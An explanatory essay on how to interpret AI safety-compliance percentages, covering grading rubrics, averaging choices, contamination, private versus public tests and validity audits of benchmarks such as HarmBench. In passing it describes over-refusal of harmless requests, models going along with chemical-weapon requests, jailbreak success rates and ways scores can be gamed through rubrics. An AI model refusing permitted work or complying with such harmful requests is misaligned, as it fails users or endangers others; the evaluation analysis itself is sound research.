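# How to read a reported AI safety-compliance percentage when the test behind it is undisclosed

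## How a safety-compliance percentage is produced

A safety-compliance percentage is the share of an AI model's test responses that a grader judged to follow the developer's safety policy. These models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The policy sets rules on what they may help with. It might forbid instructions for making nerve agents, for example, and require particular care with a user who mentions suicide. Before a release, the developer gives the model a large collection of prompts, grades the responses and publishes some of the results, usually in a system card, a report on the model's testing and safety. System cards can run past 200 pages, but an announcement has room for perhaps one number.

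In an invented example, a developer announces a new model and describes it as "98.5 percent compliant with our safety policies". The announcement ends there, without any prompts, grading rules, definition of a refusal or list of the attacks the testers tried.

The arithmetic behind such a figure is one division:

safety-compliance percentage = 100 × (responses graded as passing ÷ responses graded)

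A figure of 98.5 percent might mean 197 passes out of 200 responses, or 9,850 out of 10,000. Every developer uses the same formula, but developers differ in which responses they count and what they treat as a pass. A reader who has only the final figure can't see these choices.

### From a written policy to a number

The developer starts with its own policy. Compliance is measured against those rules, and looser rules are easier to follow. The rules also change between models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for security vulnerabilities, while the earlier Fable 5 was stricter about this task. The same response could therefore fail under the older rules and pass under the newer ones.

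Tests also cover only part of a policy. Anthropic's main test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares other firms' models, limits the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) to harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation because it considers the correct response to them a matter of judgement.

The next step is to gather prompts. Policy specialists can write them, a second AI model can play the user, or the developer can draw on production traffic, meaning real conversations between users and a deployed model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results from several kinds of test set. One consists of difficult cases from production data, chosen around situations that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. Another approximates ordinary traffic. In a third, simulated users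 press the model through long conversations about subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult cases do not represent average traffic. The invented 98.5 percent could have come from any of these test sets, and how impressive it is would depend on which one.

The developer also has to choose which configuration of the model to test, because the configuration affects how the model responds. Product operators usually give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. Many also add external safeguards, which are filters and monitors that can block a request or a response. Anthropic ran its harmful requests on Fable 5.1 in two configurations: through the programming interface with no system prompt, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the site's prompt. The share of harmless responses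 was almost five percentage points higher on the site. Both runs left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. A developer could report a single number from either configuration, or from a test with the safeguards on, and announce it in the same words.

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Testers therefore have to decide how many responses to collect for each prompt, and whether one bad response among several counts as a failure.

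Developers also choose how much of a test conversation to generate. For its test on ordinary traffic, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with an older model and had GPT-5.4 Thinking regenerate only the last reply, so it never had to build on its own earlier answers. Anthropic's tests of longer exchanges generate the whole conversation. In-house policy experts specify a persona, objectives and tactics for a synthetic user, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. Anthropic's newest suite of this kind, on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), has 160 conversations, ten for each of sixteen scenarios.

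A grader, usually another AI model, then judges each response by a rubric, the written rules for what passes. OpenAI calls this model an autograder in its *Safety evaluations hub*, a public page of results that the company last updated in May 2025. The result depends heavily on how the rubric treats responses between full help and flat refusal. Under Anthropic's criteria for influence operations, partial assistance toward a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the model doesn't finish the task. A more lenient rubric would pass some of the same responses.

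The last step is averaging, and two developers with identical transcripts and grades can still get different percentages depending on how they do it. Suppose a test has 100 conversations with ten replies from the model in each, and 15 of the 1,000 replies break the policy. If the developer counts replies, the model is 98.5 percent compliant. If the developer counts conversations and fails any that contain a bad reply, the result is 85 percent when the 15 bad replies fall in 15 different conversations, and 98 percent when they fall in only two. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that keep to policy in its simulated-user tests, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

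Pooling different kinds of harm has a similar effect. Suppose a model correctly handles all 900 prompts about harassment but only 85 of 100 prompts about weapons. The pooled figure is 985 out of 1,000, or 98.5 percent again, although the model failed on 15 percent of the weapons prompts. Averaging the two category scores with equal weight gives 92.5 percent.

### Two opposite senses of "compliance"

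A model can comply with a policy, or it can comply with a request. When the request is harmful, these are opposites.

In the invented announcement, "compliance" means keeping to the policy, so higher is better. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI, it means going along with dangerous requests. The researchers took exam-style questions that probe potentially dangerous knowledge of chemistry and rewrote them as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. They then reported a "dangerous request compliance rate" for four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with 50 percent of the requests, and the other three models with fewer than 15 percent. Newer models have long since replaced all four. On that scale, a score of 98.5 percent would mean that a model helped with nearly every dangerous request it received.

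A high compliance score can also be good because the requests are harmless. The "compliance rate" in the Artificial Analysis index is the share of harmless tasks that a model carries out. OpenAI uses "comply" for both kinds of request on its evaluations hub, where one test checks that the model does not comply with requests for disallowed content and another checks that it complied with a benign request.

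Subtracting the percentage of responses that comply with the request from 100 gives the percentage that comply with the policy if every prompt in the test is harmful and the grader labels every response as either helping with the harm or following the policy. The subtraction doesn't work if the test includes harmless prompts, because a model that answers one complies with both the request and the policy.

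### The main published measures

System cards mostly use narrower measures with their own names, and a reader is most likely to find these behind a headline figure.

| Measure | What it is | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate (Anthropic) | Share of harmful prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm | Higher |
| not_unsafe (OpenAI) | Share of responses free of output that the company's policy disallows | Higher |
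| Safe completion rate | Share of responses that help as far as the safety policy allows, whether or not they decline anything | Higher |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless prompts that the model declined | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that obtain harmful help | Lower |

None of these means much alone. As Artificial Analysis points out, a model that refused everything would come top of any ranking that scored only refusals of harmful requests. Its index therefore combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving the refusals more weight. Anthropic measures the two separately, but its benign prompts cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful ones. If the invented 98.5 percent is a not_unsafe score, the model might rarely refuse harmless requests, or it might refuse half of all nurses who ask about overdoses.

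Attack success rates measure how often jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to get a model to give help that its safety training should prevent. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In those results, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4 percent chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance of breaking those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Some publishers instead report how often the safeguards hold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking card, for example, gives a "defender success rate", where higher is better. Readers therefore have to check whether a high number is good or bad before comparing rates.

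### How much of the test comes with the number

The invented announcement is a bare number. Its readers can believe it or not, and there is little else they can do with it.

Readers can evaluate a percentage better when its method is described, as in the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards. These define the measure, describe where the prompts came from and state at least some of the model's settings, but the companies keep most of the prompts and the individual grades private. A reader can therefore work out whether the test is relevant to the use they have in mind, but cannot check whether the responses were graded correctly.

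To dispute a verdict and recalculate the percentage, an outsider needs the released prompts, the responses and the verdict on each response. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, partly meets this need. It tested 24 prominent models on five existing safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest, whose prompts other researchers can read and reuse.

An independent tester can still withhold information. Gray Swan tests other companies' models and publishes results for each model, but it keeps the test items private. According to Kaiyom and colleagues, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, reported results for five language models without naming them.

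Many models are released without even a bare figure such as 98.5 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story on the review, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the releases. Only nine of the 857, about 1 percent, had a result available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which by subtraction leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result that could be matched to a specific model. The review counted only published results, so the companies may have run tests they didn't disclose.

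### What a number without its test is worth

Opinion divides over how much a reader should make of such a figure when the test stays private.

Some hold that the figure is still informative, because a private test is harder to train for and because a developer can run it on successive models and watch for a decline. Gray Swan, for example, says it withholds its test items to keep them out of training data. Others hold that a figure without its test supports no safety claim, since nobody outside the company can tell what it measured. Kaiyom and colleagues make a milder form of this complaint about outside evaluations, whose opacity they say restricts the public's ability to interpret the results. Others care more about who does the testing than about what the developer discloses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, for example, objects to "a private company grading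 its own homework".

Evidence can settle part of this dispute. It can show how far a developer can move the figure through its choice of prompts or its definition of a refusal without outsiders noticing, and whether the system it tested is the one people use. It can also show whether an average over test prompts gives any information about a determined attacker or an ordinary day's traffic, and whether outside checkers get enough access to check what matters.

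## The case for publishing a figure while keeping the test private

Defenders of private AI tests argue that their scores can still be meaningful, just as exam marks are when exam boards keep the questions secret until the exam. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as a model. The College Board, which runs it, hides the live questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict college grades.

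On this view, a developer that announces 98.5 percent and keeps the prompts private is protecting the figure's value. If it published the prompts, its next model might score 99.9 percent only because the prompts were in its training data, and readers would learn less from the score. Secrecy also keeps dangerous material and users' conversations off the internet, and makes the scoring rules harder to exploit. These are good reasons to withhold something, but it is less clear that they justify withholding everything except the number.

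### Contamination

Language models train on text from much of the internet, so test prompts posted online can end up in a later model's training data and inflate its score. Gray Swan keeps its test private to avoid this problem, which researchers call contamination. Google advises developers to keep safety test data out of the training data for both models and the classifiers used with them.

Prompts can also leak without anyone posting them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who queries a proprietary model through the developer's programming interface sends the developer every prompt in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts help, but the tester has to trust the developer to honour them. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and several testing organisations, tried a technical alternative. They loaded a Google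 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, went into the same enclave. The testers received aggregate results without seeing the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts.

The evidence of contamination is strong for AI benchmarks in general. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models gain more from such leaks. The evidence on safety tests is less direct because much of it concerns guardrail models (small classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot), whereas a compliance percentage describes the chatbot itself.

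Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. The accuracy of one of IBM's models fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts were also subtler, which may explain some of the drop, since about half of them disguised a harmful request as research or corporate business.

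*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for protectai-v2, a widely used detector of prompt attacks. The detector scored perfectly on a test that overlaps with public data, then caught none of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a collection of 200 requests, half of them harmless. *GuardNet* attributes the gap to memorisation and treats JailbreakBench as unseen, whereas Young counts it among the public prompts that models may have memorised. Both could be right, because a public prompt inflates a model's score only if the model trained on it, though a gap between two scores can't establish that it did.

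Contamination of public safety tests is likely, though its size for chatbots is uncertain, and keeping a test private prevents less of it than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types and argue that a private test set stops only the direct type, in which the items themselves enter the training data. A model may still have trained on the documents behind the items, or on later events that gave away the answers, or it may look up the answers during the test. In the fifth type, which they call distributional, the items are new but follow a pattern so familiar from training that the model can respond to the pattern alone. This type probably matters most for safety tests, and public safety sets seem prone to it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that two of the most influential sets, AdvBench and HarmBench,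 rely heavily on overtly sinister wording and contain many near-duplicates. A developer that writes secret prompts in the same style may get the same inflated score.

A test can also be secret from everyone except the people who train the model. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI disclosed that two of its tests were splits of its training data. They covered prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. OpenAI said the results therefore did not show how the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a better arrangement for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

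Defenders can reply that a careful company separates its testers from its trainers. At Google, a group outside the model development team runs what the company calls assurance evaluations, and only "high-level insights" go back into training. This is a real safeguard, but a reader who sees only the 98.5 percent figure can't tell whether the developer used one like it.

Contamination also doesn't explain why an announcement leaves out the number of prompts, an outline of the rubric or the error bars. A model can't memorise a test by learning that it has 2,000 items. MLCommons publishes the hazard categories covered by AILuminate's private prompts and states that there are 12,000 of these prompts per language. OpenAI reports 95 percent confidence intervals with its results on the secret jailbreak prompts.

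### Dangerous prompts and users' conversations

A serious test of whether a model will help with nerve agents has to ask about the difficult steps, and any response that fails may explain one of them, so publishing the graded transcripts could reveal those steps. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, a proposal for scrutinising developers' safety documents, accepts that some technical details should stay private because they could facilitate misuse. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the enclave pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) name cybersecurity tests and government bodies' tests as especially sensitive.

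The argument for keeping the test private is very strong for weapons and serious cyberattacks, and weak for a test of whether the model refuses harmless questions from nurses. Categories such as harassment fall in between, because publication is unpleasant but hardly a security risk. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 37,660 records from a Chinese-language safety test, with the prompts, the responses of four models and a verdict on each response. The release includes the responses they labelled unsafe. They held back their internal policy, the prompts for the models that set the reference verdicts, and the reusable templates they had used to disguise requests.

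Those templates support the case for secrecy, because a disguise that gets an abusive message out of a model may also get a weapons recipe out of it. Even a test in a mild category can therefore contain a dangerous attack. This justifies keeping jailbreak tests private in almost any category, but it doesn't justify withholding a test made up of undisguised requests for abusive messages.

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold a test, and it applies to some of the most realistic ones. OpenAI handled the conversations in its ordinary-traffic test under its privacy policy. Even de-identified conversations might not be fit to publish, because someone who describes a crisis at length may be recognisable from the details. Stanford's HELM project publishes almost everything, but according to Truong and colleagues, its medical version withholds certain items to comply with health data rules and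 protect patients.

But many safety tests contain no user material. Yang and colleagues, for example, wrote most of their base prompts by hand and took none from user conversations. When a test does include user material, the duty to protect privacy covers what people wrote, not the number of conversations or the score in each category. A developer that cites privacy should at least be able to say that its prompts came from users.

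### Gaming the rubric

Suppose a developer learns that a grader passes any response about self-harm that includes a helpline number. It could train its model to add the number to every such response, whatever else the response says, and the score would rise without the model becoming safer. This is why Truong and colleagues want to keep secret the prompts, the rule for judging a response, and the formula that combines the grades.

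Supporters of private tests draw on economic models of incentives. In one, by Ederer and colleagues (2018), an employer rewards a worker on several measures of performance but hides how much each will count. A risk-averse worker then has to spread effort across all of them. Under some conditions, this works better than any transparent scheme. For similar reasons, AILuminate has a public practice test and a hidden official one. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* states that the hidden prompts are meant to prevent "overfitting systems to the test".

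But these arrangements have two parties, one that sets the rules and one that is scored. A developer that writes its own rubric and grades its own model is both. Hiding the rubric from the public doesn't stop the developer from training toward it. Secrecy therefore makes much more sense for Gray Swan or MLCommons, which test other companies' models, than for the company in the invented announcement. That company could still argue that a detailed rubric would show attackers exactly where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers lies. This is a reason to withhold the rules for borderline cases, but publishing an outline that covers basic points, such as whether partial help counts as a failure, would give attackers little.

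Hidden prompts don't prevent every kind of gaming by outsiders either. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who write their own prompts, so developers can't know them in advance. Yet Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest, according to Truong and colleagues. A developer with a private test could likewise try many versions of a model or rubric and publish only the best result. Repeated scoring also leaks information. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes an online practice test for developers that uses the same private evaluator as the official test and about half of the full prompt set. With enough practice runs, a developer could learn a good deal about how the evaluator scores responses, even without reading its rules.

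Truong and colleagues make a full case for secrecy, but they want the design of a test to be public, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They don't defend publishing a figure without this information.

### What a private test can track

A private test is most useful for comparing models. If the invented model's predecessor scored 97.0 percent on the same prompts with the same grader, a score of 98.5 percent means that failures fell by half. Readers can learn this without seeing a prompt, provided they trust the developer to have kept the test constant. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says the older models' scores are "intended to shed light on relative performance", though it warns against comparing them with figures from earlier cards. The share of attacks hidden in outside content that the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, so failures fell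 from 3.77 to 0.21 per hundred attempts, a factor of about 18.

Some developers keep a private test for several model generations. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses an internal set of policy-violating requests from the Grok 4 card. But an old test eventually stops being informative. OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection tests because nearly all recent models passed them.

Developers can also use a private test to catch a decline before release. OpenAI used its test on ordinary traffic primarily for this, and said it would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had worsened substantially. In earlier research, OpenAI had compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release, and found that it could predict whether violation rates would rise very significantly. That is better support than most private tests have, although OpenAI did the checking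 itself.

Results by category are similarly useful because a developer can tell from them where to work next, which is not possible from a single pooled percentage. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking improved significantly on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity but became slightly worse at resisting attacks through function calls, the requests a model sends to other software.

A comparison that looks fair can still favour the newer model if the test targets older models' failures, as OpenAI's set of difficult cases does. Suppose two models each fail on one prompt in ten, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer builds a test only from prompts the older model failed, and the older model fails them all again, it scores zero. The newer model scores about 90 percent, although it is no safer overall. Real tests are less extreme, but OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its static jailbreak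 results, saying that two older models' lower scores are expected because attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier systems.

A comparison also leaves out how well either model performed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card gives its automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the main text test, where lower is better, the score rose by 1.17 percentage points. That more than triples the score if the older model's was 0.5 percent, but raises it by about 6 percent of its old value if it was 20 percent. The company says its reviewers found the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. That is reassuring if true, but outsiders can't repeat the review without the responses.

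Defenders can answer that nobody has agreed on an acceptable level, and that people already use the older model, so the practical question is whether its replacement is worse. This is reasonable as long as the two models can do roughly the same things. But GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Any harmful help Astra gives on that subject may be far more useful to an attacker than anything its predecessor could offer, so a lower failure rate need not mean less harm.

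## The case that a figure without its test supports no safety claim

Critics of undisclosed tests object mainly to inferring safety from a score. Readers who see the hypothetical 98.5 percent are likely to conclude that the model is safe, or at least safer than the last one. Measurement researchers argue that this conclusion needs its own justification, which nobody outside the company can examine while the test stays private.

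### Data, claim and warrant

*AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo last updated in June 2026, treats evaluation as inference, in which the tester sees a model's responses and infers something unseen about the model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook's division of this inference into three parts. The data are the passes and fails on individual prompts. The claim is the conclusion, for example that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is the reason to believe that the data support the claim.

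A thermometer reading of 39°C supports the claim that a child has a fever because people know what makes the reading rise. Someone who finds "39" on a scrap of paper has no such basis for a conclusion. Critics see the 98.5 percent in much the same way. To support a safety claim, the figure would need to come with reasons to think that the prompts resemble the requests that matter, that the grader can recognise a harmful answer, and that a model can score higher only by following the policy more reliably.

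Measurement researchers call this last condition construct validity. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A test has construct validity if its score measures the intended construct. Stewart and colleagues use a strict version from Borsboom and colleagues (2004), which requires that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the score. Truong and Koyejo adopt the same standard but warn that data alone can't show that a test meets it, because different underlying structures can produce identical responses. Testers have to build the case from several kinds of evidence. Publishing the prompts would let other people look for that evidence, though it wouldn't make the test valid.

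How much evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra requires little further evidence, but claiming that it reasons like a human expert requires a great deal. The same is true of claims about the invented model. "It passed 98.5 percent of our prompts" requires only honest counting. "It refuses harmful requests" requires a good sample of such requests and a reliable grader, and "it is safe to release" requires far more. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* reduces the approach to three questions: what someone claims about the system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. From the announcement, a reader can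 answer the first question only vaguely and the other two not at all.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, apply similar reasoning to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They separate descriptive statements, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as "mitigations adequate". They say a reviewer needs the prompts, the grading procedure, the rubric and the exact version of the model to evaluate the claim that it refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts. They accept that some of this material is too dangerous to publish, and propose that a small panel of outside experts examine it in confidence. If even that is impossible, a paper may still mention the result as context, but the result "loses the right to function as a strong scientific warrant". The same reasoning applies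 to company announcements. Confidential review also answers much of the security argument for secrecy, because outside experts can examine a test without making it public.

### An audit of a public safety test

This would matter less if safety tests usually measured what their names suggest. Stewart and colleagues examined Stanford's HELM Safety, a test anyone can inspect, which averages results from five datasets into one score. They asked whether any part of it measures a single attribute they call harmful refusal, meaning a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. Harmful refusal is a promising candidate for a real attribute because developers deliberately train models to have it. The researchers analyzed the 81 of 87 models on the June 2026 leaderboard that had complete records.

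Four of the five datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and nearly every model passed nearly every prompt. These datasets are now too saturated to be useful for comparing these models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, had results that varied enough to examine more closely. Two AI graders had marked each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks. Of the 400 prompts, 398 were usable: 199 ask directly for harmful help, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

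A table of passes and fails doesn't show by itself how many attributes lie behind it. If a model passes some prompts and fails others, the prompts may measure different things, or they may measure one thing at different levels of difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can help to separate these explanations. In its common one-trait form, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

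P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ equals b, the model has a 50 percent chance of passing. When a is 2, a model whose θ is one unit above b has an 88 percent chance, and a model whose θ is one unit below b has a 12 percent chance. In a version with several traits, a model has a separate θ for each trait.

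Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various versions to the rest, and compared each version's predictions with the hidden responses. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better.

| How the statistical model explains the responses | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| The same 67 percent chance of passing for every response (a baseline calculated here for scale) | about 0.63 |
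| One trait (best version) | 0.322 |
| Two to ten traits, with no labels for the prompts | about 0.28 |
| Three traits: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven traits: HarmBench's own subject categories | 0.255 |

The three-trait version beat the best one-trait version in all five splits, so the result probably isn't an accident of which responses the researchers hid. The improvement is fairly modest. The one-trait version gave the actual outcomes an average probability (geometric mean) of about 72 percent, and the three-trait version about 77 percent. One trait, together with the difficulty of each prompt, already explains a good deal. The number of traits is still unclear, because versions with three and seven predict almost equally well.

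Copyright differs most from the other categories. Models' estimated scores on direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785, where 1 would mean a perfect match, but copyright scores had a correlation of only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues think this is because a model's ability to recite a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, using two traits still gave better predictions than using one (a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293, where lower is better), but they don't regard this as proof of two distinct attributes.

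Even so, mixing copyright prompts with harmful requests in one score could badly mislead a reader. One model might decline all 298 direct and contextual harmful requests but recite protected text for 65 of the 100 copyright prompts. Another might recite no protected text but help with 65 of the 298 harmful requests. Both would score 333 out of 398, or 83.7 percent, but a parent or a police officer would be unlikely to consider them equally safe.

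Stewart and colleagues also checked whether it mattered who had built a model. If the tendency to refuse harmful requests alone determined the responses, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same estimated tendency would have the same chance of passing any given prompt. Exam designers use this kind of check, called differential item functioning, to find questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. After matching on the overall score, the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models still differed on 13 of the 398 prompts. When the researchers matched them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, the models differed on only one. A second statistical method showed a similar drop, from 17 prompts to 2.

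Most of the apparent differences between the developers may therefore come from grouping unlike prompts together. Stewart and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the separate scores use the same prompts that are under examination, which could hide real differences between developers. The method also can't establish whose models are safer. It flagged no prompts when comparing models available only through their developers with models whose weights can be downloaded, even though the first group passed 77.6 percent of the prompts and the second passed 50.7 percent.

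The audit has other limits. Eighty-one models are few for 398 prompts, and models from one developer are not independent cases, since they share training methods. The newest models date from November 2025. All the verdicts came from two AI graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader. They also studied only one benchmark, so their result alone can't show that other refusal tests have the same problem.

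### Whether other safety tests have similar problems

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared far more tests, but with a cruder method. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Two tests of the same attribute should rank models similarly, but the correlations between rankings from refusal tests varied widely and were often near or below zero.

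A test's scoring method predicted its rankings better than its subject matter did. For instance, the rankings from one multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with AI graders. Because "refusal" may cover several tendencies that each deserve a test, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. But if "refusal" does cover several tendencies, a developer that reports a refusal score without disclosing the test hasn't said which one it measured.

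They also found that models' accuracy on BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. In one question, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

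Sometimes the flaw is much cruder. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined MSSBench, which tests whether models notice danger in a photograph. For example, a question about camera settings for moving trains is harmless from someone above a rail yard but alarming from someone standing on the track. In the chat part of the test, the unsafe photographs happened to be larger. A rule that ignored the content and called a picture unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right in 82.3 percent of 1,200 cases, which tied or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. The researchers could find the flaw because the files were public, and they released a corrected subset on which the rule does no better than chance.

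Many safety tests also lack a clear definition of what they should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or societal standard. It also describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which a set of prompts stands in for safety and a numerical score stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts.

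These findings are all about public tests, so they don't show that private tests are worse. A developer with a large safety team may well have checked its own test more thoroughly than anyone checked MSSBench. But the findings do make it unreasonable to assume that a test is valid. HarmBench and BBQ are prominent tests by serious researchers, and it took outsiders with the detailed results to discover what else affected their scores.

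Comparing models does not fully solve the problem either. Even if the invented model fails half as often as its predecessor on the same test, the entire improvement could come from refusing to recite song lyrics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that using the same procedure on both systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

A developer could let outsiders check some of this without publishing a single prompt. Testing whether the items measure one trait or several requires only a table of which models passed which items, and a category label for each item would make the test more informative. Most companies would give up little by releasing this. Its value would be limited, though, because a developer usually tests only a few models, and Stewart and colleagues considered even 81 a small group. The table also wouldn't have revealed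 the image sizes in MSSBench.

### How much outsiders can check at present

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic piece of information needed to run the test again. For most benchmarks, this basic information was only two settings, the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the outside testers disclosed 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average and the developers disclosed none.

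Outside confirmation was rare too. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of those groups (51.9 percent) the scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold. That share depends heavily on what is counted. Among all model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2 percent had a gap that large between parties. The threshold also ignores sampling error, and two honest runs of a short test can differ by 5 percent by chance.

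*Evaluation Cards* covers every kind of AI evaluation, including mathematics and coding, so its overall percentages are not rates for safety tests. The developer was the only source for only 0.8 percent of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 percent on benchmarks for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. However, the collection draws largely on leaderboards and shared evaluation tools, so it would probably never include a developer's private compliance test.

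System cards are closer to the invented announcement. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula summarises a review by its Centre for AI Security and Safety. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

The reviewers concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or configurations the public can't use. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and how its models compare with others.

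Simula also objects to how the card presents bad news. Mythos 5 was worse than earlier models at resisting prompt injection and at handling self-harm. Anthropic reported both declines, but the reviewers thought it gave them too little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. A patient reader of the card could still find them, but someone who has only a compliance percentage is like a reader who sees only the headline and has no way to find such declines.

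### When a blended score is good enough

The obvious reply is that people rely on blended scores all the time. Doctors give newborns an Apgar score, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The total is useful even though the signs needn't rise and fall together and nobody thinks they measure one hidden attribute. Desai and colleagues mention this score as an exception to their own method. A compliance percentage might work the same way, as a rough index of many different failures.

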